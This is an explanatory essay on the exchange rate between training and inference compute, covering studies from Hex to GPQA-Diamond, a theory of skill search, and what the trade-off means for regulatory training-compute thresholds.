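The first careful measurement predates reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself and uses the network to guide a search through possible moves. Every network trained with a search of 64 nodes (positions examined) per move. Jones then measured playing strength on the 9 × 9 board with test-time searches of one to 512 nodes.

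At equal strength, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the test-time compute, which gives ρ = 1.18. The curves of equal performance were nearly straight, but they ended at a search of one node, where test-time compute could not be reduced further. Test-time compute varied by a factor of 512, so the trade could cover at most about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected to need far less test-time compute than training compute. That is true in absolute terms, since a 64-node search with a small network that could play perfectly takes about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per move, while the longest training runs used about 10¹⁷. Jones suggested that search takes less compute because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But the exchange rate compares the factors by which the two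 amounts change, and those were similar. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the training half of the result but not the exchange rate.

### A survey of techniques for language models

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far various techniques could trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. The table uses their figures as given in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The last column shows the average ρ, which is the inference span divided by the training span.

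| Technique | Span in training (orders of magnitude) | Span in inference | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | About 1 | About 1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Their rule of thumb was that each technique could save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Sampling has the worst exchange rate when outputs are easy to verify, but it works over by far the widest range. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, most techniques can trade only a few orders of magnitude.

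Many studies estimate how much extra training compute would match the improvement from a technique, but don't compare this with the inference compute the technique uses, so they give only half of an exchange rate. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), for example, finds that combining retrieval with other test-time methods is worth at least 11 times the training compute on MMLU. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports typical gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute for a range of techniques. Most of these techniques left inference compute unchanged, but some raised it by up to about 100 times, so techniques with equal gains can have very different exchange rates.

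### The 2026 estimate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it does not necessarily represent the institute's view. The estimate uses scores and token counts from public test runs by the firm Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

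Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and sorted their runs into eight bands by number of output tokens. Averaging the ten best scores in each combination of bands gave one curve per training band. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

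On all four tests in this part of the analysis, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. The best results therefore required both a lot of training compute and a large token budget.

The finding about training is probably more reliable than the figure of 1.4. Each band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in bands nominally a factor of ten apart can differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 30. For many closed models, the training compute is a rough estimate. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, with better data and training methods, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of compute.

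Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. If model size grows as the square root of training compute, as in Chinchilla, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Each token then takes about a third of the compute, so 25 times the tokens takes only eight times the FLOP, and ρ falls from 1.4 to 0.9. For long solutions, attention increases the compute per token, which raises ρ. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges the problem with tokens and notes that the data do not cover repeated sampling with selection.

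### Why the rate depends on the task

A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model gained between low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests.

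Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this that inference replaces training best on hard, long tasks, but the slopes suggest the opposite. Inference can replace training only if it closes the gap between the smaller model and the larger one, and on hard tests that gap widens as both models use more tokens. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its simple linear model of best-of-N, the advantage of extra inference over extra training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

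### A theory of both kinds of scaling

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, tried to derive the effects of training and inference from one model, which they call directed stochastic skill search. Training gives a language model a set of skills, and solving a problem is a walk from one skill to another. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the language model chooses the right next skill with some probability and applies it correctly with another. The product of the two, r, is the chance that the step makes progress. If it does not, the model can try again. With T steps, it succeeds if at least m of them make progress:

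P(success) = Σ (T choose j)·r^j·(1 − r)^(T−j), for j from m to T

For a task with five skills and a success probability of r = 0.2 per step, 25 steps give a 58 per cent chance of completing the task. If weaker training halves r to 0.1, that chance falls to 10 per cent, but doubling the steps to 50 restores it to 57 per cent. When r is small, the chance of completing the task depends almost entirely on r multiplied by the number of steps, T. If inference compute is counted in tokens, ρ is therefore the rate at which r grows with training compute. ρ would be 1.4 only if a tenfold cut in training compute made each step 25 times less likely to succeed.

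Ellis-Mohr and colleagues link r to training in two ways. In the first, a model learns concepts from text and builds skills from concepts, with advanced skills depending on simpler ones. This gives nearly straight curves of equal performance, like those for Hex, and accuracy that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In the second, they use an S-shaped curve to convert the loss from the Chinchilla formula into a chance of success. They can then choose model size, training data and tokens per task together to maximise success within a total compute budget. In a hypothetical example, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rose with the budget.

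The theory also explains why inference can make training more valuable. If a task requires one skill and the model has t steps, a small increase in r raises the chance of success by t(1 − r)^(t−1) times that increase. At r = 0.01, this factor is 1 for a single step and about 37 for 99 steps. On a hard task, a better-trained model may therefore gain more from extra tokens, as gpt-oss-120b did on SciCode.

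So far the theory explains known patterns better than it predicts new ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues chose its constants to resemble published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the resemblance is not an independent test. They also assume that the model never loses earlier progress and that a perfect verifier picks the best attempt when the model makes several.

### What a tenfold cut in training costs

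Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and each task then takes 10¹⁶ FLOP (100,000 tokens from a model with 50 billion active parameters). If ρ is 1.4 in FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 25 times as much per task, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Which model uses less compute in total depends on the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Total with 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Total with 10²⁴ FLOP of training |
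|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 38 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The model with less training uses 90 per cent less compute than the other model for 1,000 tasks, but more than 12 times as much for a billion. Cutting training therefore suits someone with a few important tasks far better than a company serving the public. It also works only if the model with less training can reach the target score.

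### Rules that identify powerful models by training compute

The exchange rate matters for regulation because several rules use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure together with a revenue test. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU and US thresholds do not count inference.

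A model below a threshold might therefore perform like one above it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which implies ρ = 1.33. Elsewhere Ord estimates that ten times the inference compute has the same effect as 3 to 10 times the training compute, which puts ρ between 1 and 2.1. The extra inference compute needed to offset a large cut in training compute varies enormously over that range.

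| ρ | Training cut 10-fold | Training cut 100-fold | Training cut 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| 1.18 (Hex) | 15× | 230× | 3,400× |
| 1.4 (2026 estimate) | 25× | 630× | 16,000× |
| 2.1 | 125× | 16,000× | 2 million× |

The first column is within reach of many users. The last holds only if the trade-off continues across three orders of magnitude of training compute, which is beyond the range of most measurements. Ord accepts that current techniques often plateau before that point, but notes that companies are finding ways to use more inference compute before plateauing. The greatest concern is a user who spends very heavily on each of a few dangerous tasks, since their total spending can still be small.

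Inference can also weaken a threshold by improving training. A developer can use a model with a large inference budget to produce good answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, improved this way, but Ord notes that no one has shown the method working on the same scale for language models. Under the EU AI Act, the inference compute used in this process counts as training compute, though Ord adds that oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the EU market.

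The main argument for keeping thresholds is that models with more training also benefit from more inference, so the strongest systems are still likely to be above them. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this. Training compute is also fairly easy to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect because risk varies continuously, but argues that a useful threshold must compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient for governing a model after training.

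An exchange rate can help regulators set a safety margin for training-compute thresholds. Suppose they want to catch any system that performs like a 10²⁵-FLOP model. With ρ = 1.4, the threshold should be 10²⁴ FLOP if they expect some users to spend 25 times the usual inference compute, and 10²³ FLOP if they expect 630 times. Such low thresholds would cover many ordinary models, so Ord suggests applying a lower threshold only to models trained to use a lot of inference compute.

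Regulators could instead test capabilities directly with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this under its existing law, which lets regulators designate a model because of its capabilities, but that California could not under SB 53. The EU's code of practice already asks developers to take inference compute into account. Testing does not require a single exchange rate for all tasks, which the evidence does not support. Regulators still have to decide which models to test, and training compute is a reasonable guide for that.

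### Predicting scores and predicting what developers will build

A law can predict how well a system will perform without showing that anyone will build it. The laws covered so far support different kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | Law that helps | What else the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of an existing model with more samples | Pass@k curve | Enough samples on the hardest problems |
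| Success rate with given numbers of solutions and verifications | Measured best-of-N curves | The same verifier and similar problems |
| Score after a cut in training and a rise in inference | Exchange rate | The smaller model's plateau on that task |
| Best model size and data for a planned use | Chinchilla or Train-to-Test law | Budgets and expected use |
| What developers will release | No law by itself | Demand, prices, hardware and regulation |

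An exchange rate can contribute to the last kind of forecast if developers minimise total compute for a given level of performance. Let T be training compute and I the total inference compute over the model's life. Raising T by one per cent allows I to fall by ρ per cent. At the cheapest point the extra cost equals the saving, so

T = ρI

Epoch AI argues that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. With ρ = 1.4, training gets 58 per cent of the compute and inference gets 42 per cent. Even with ρ = 2, training gets only two thirds.

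The same condition implies that if the developer expects n similar tasks, the best training compute grows as n^(1/(1+ρ)), or n^0.42 when ρ = 1.4. Ten times as many tasks then calls for 2.6 times the training compute and about a quarter of the inference compute per task. As Epoch AI notes, this assumes that developers can foresee demand and that training and inference compute can still be traded for each other.

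Actual choices also depend on prices, which change quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year, but other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that a system that is expensive to run today may therefore not stay expensive for long. Developers have also moved towards models that are smaller relative to the Chinchilla optimum, with relative size falling by about 42 per cent a year in Ruiloba Portilla's data. Scaling laws that include inference explain the direction of this trend, but its rate was measured from data.

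Forecasters who extend past trends also need to know why inference compute rose. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If a model uses ten times the tokens because it now writes a whole program instead of one function, the increase doesn't show how much training those tokens could replace. To estimate ρ, a forecaster has to hold the task fixed and vary only the compute.
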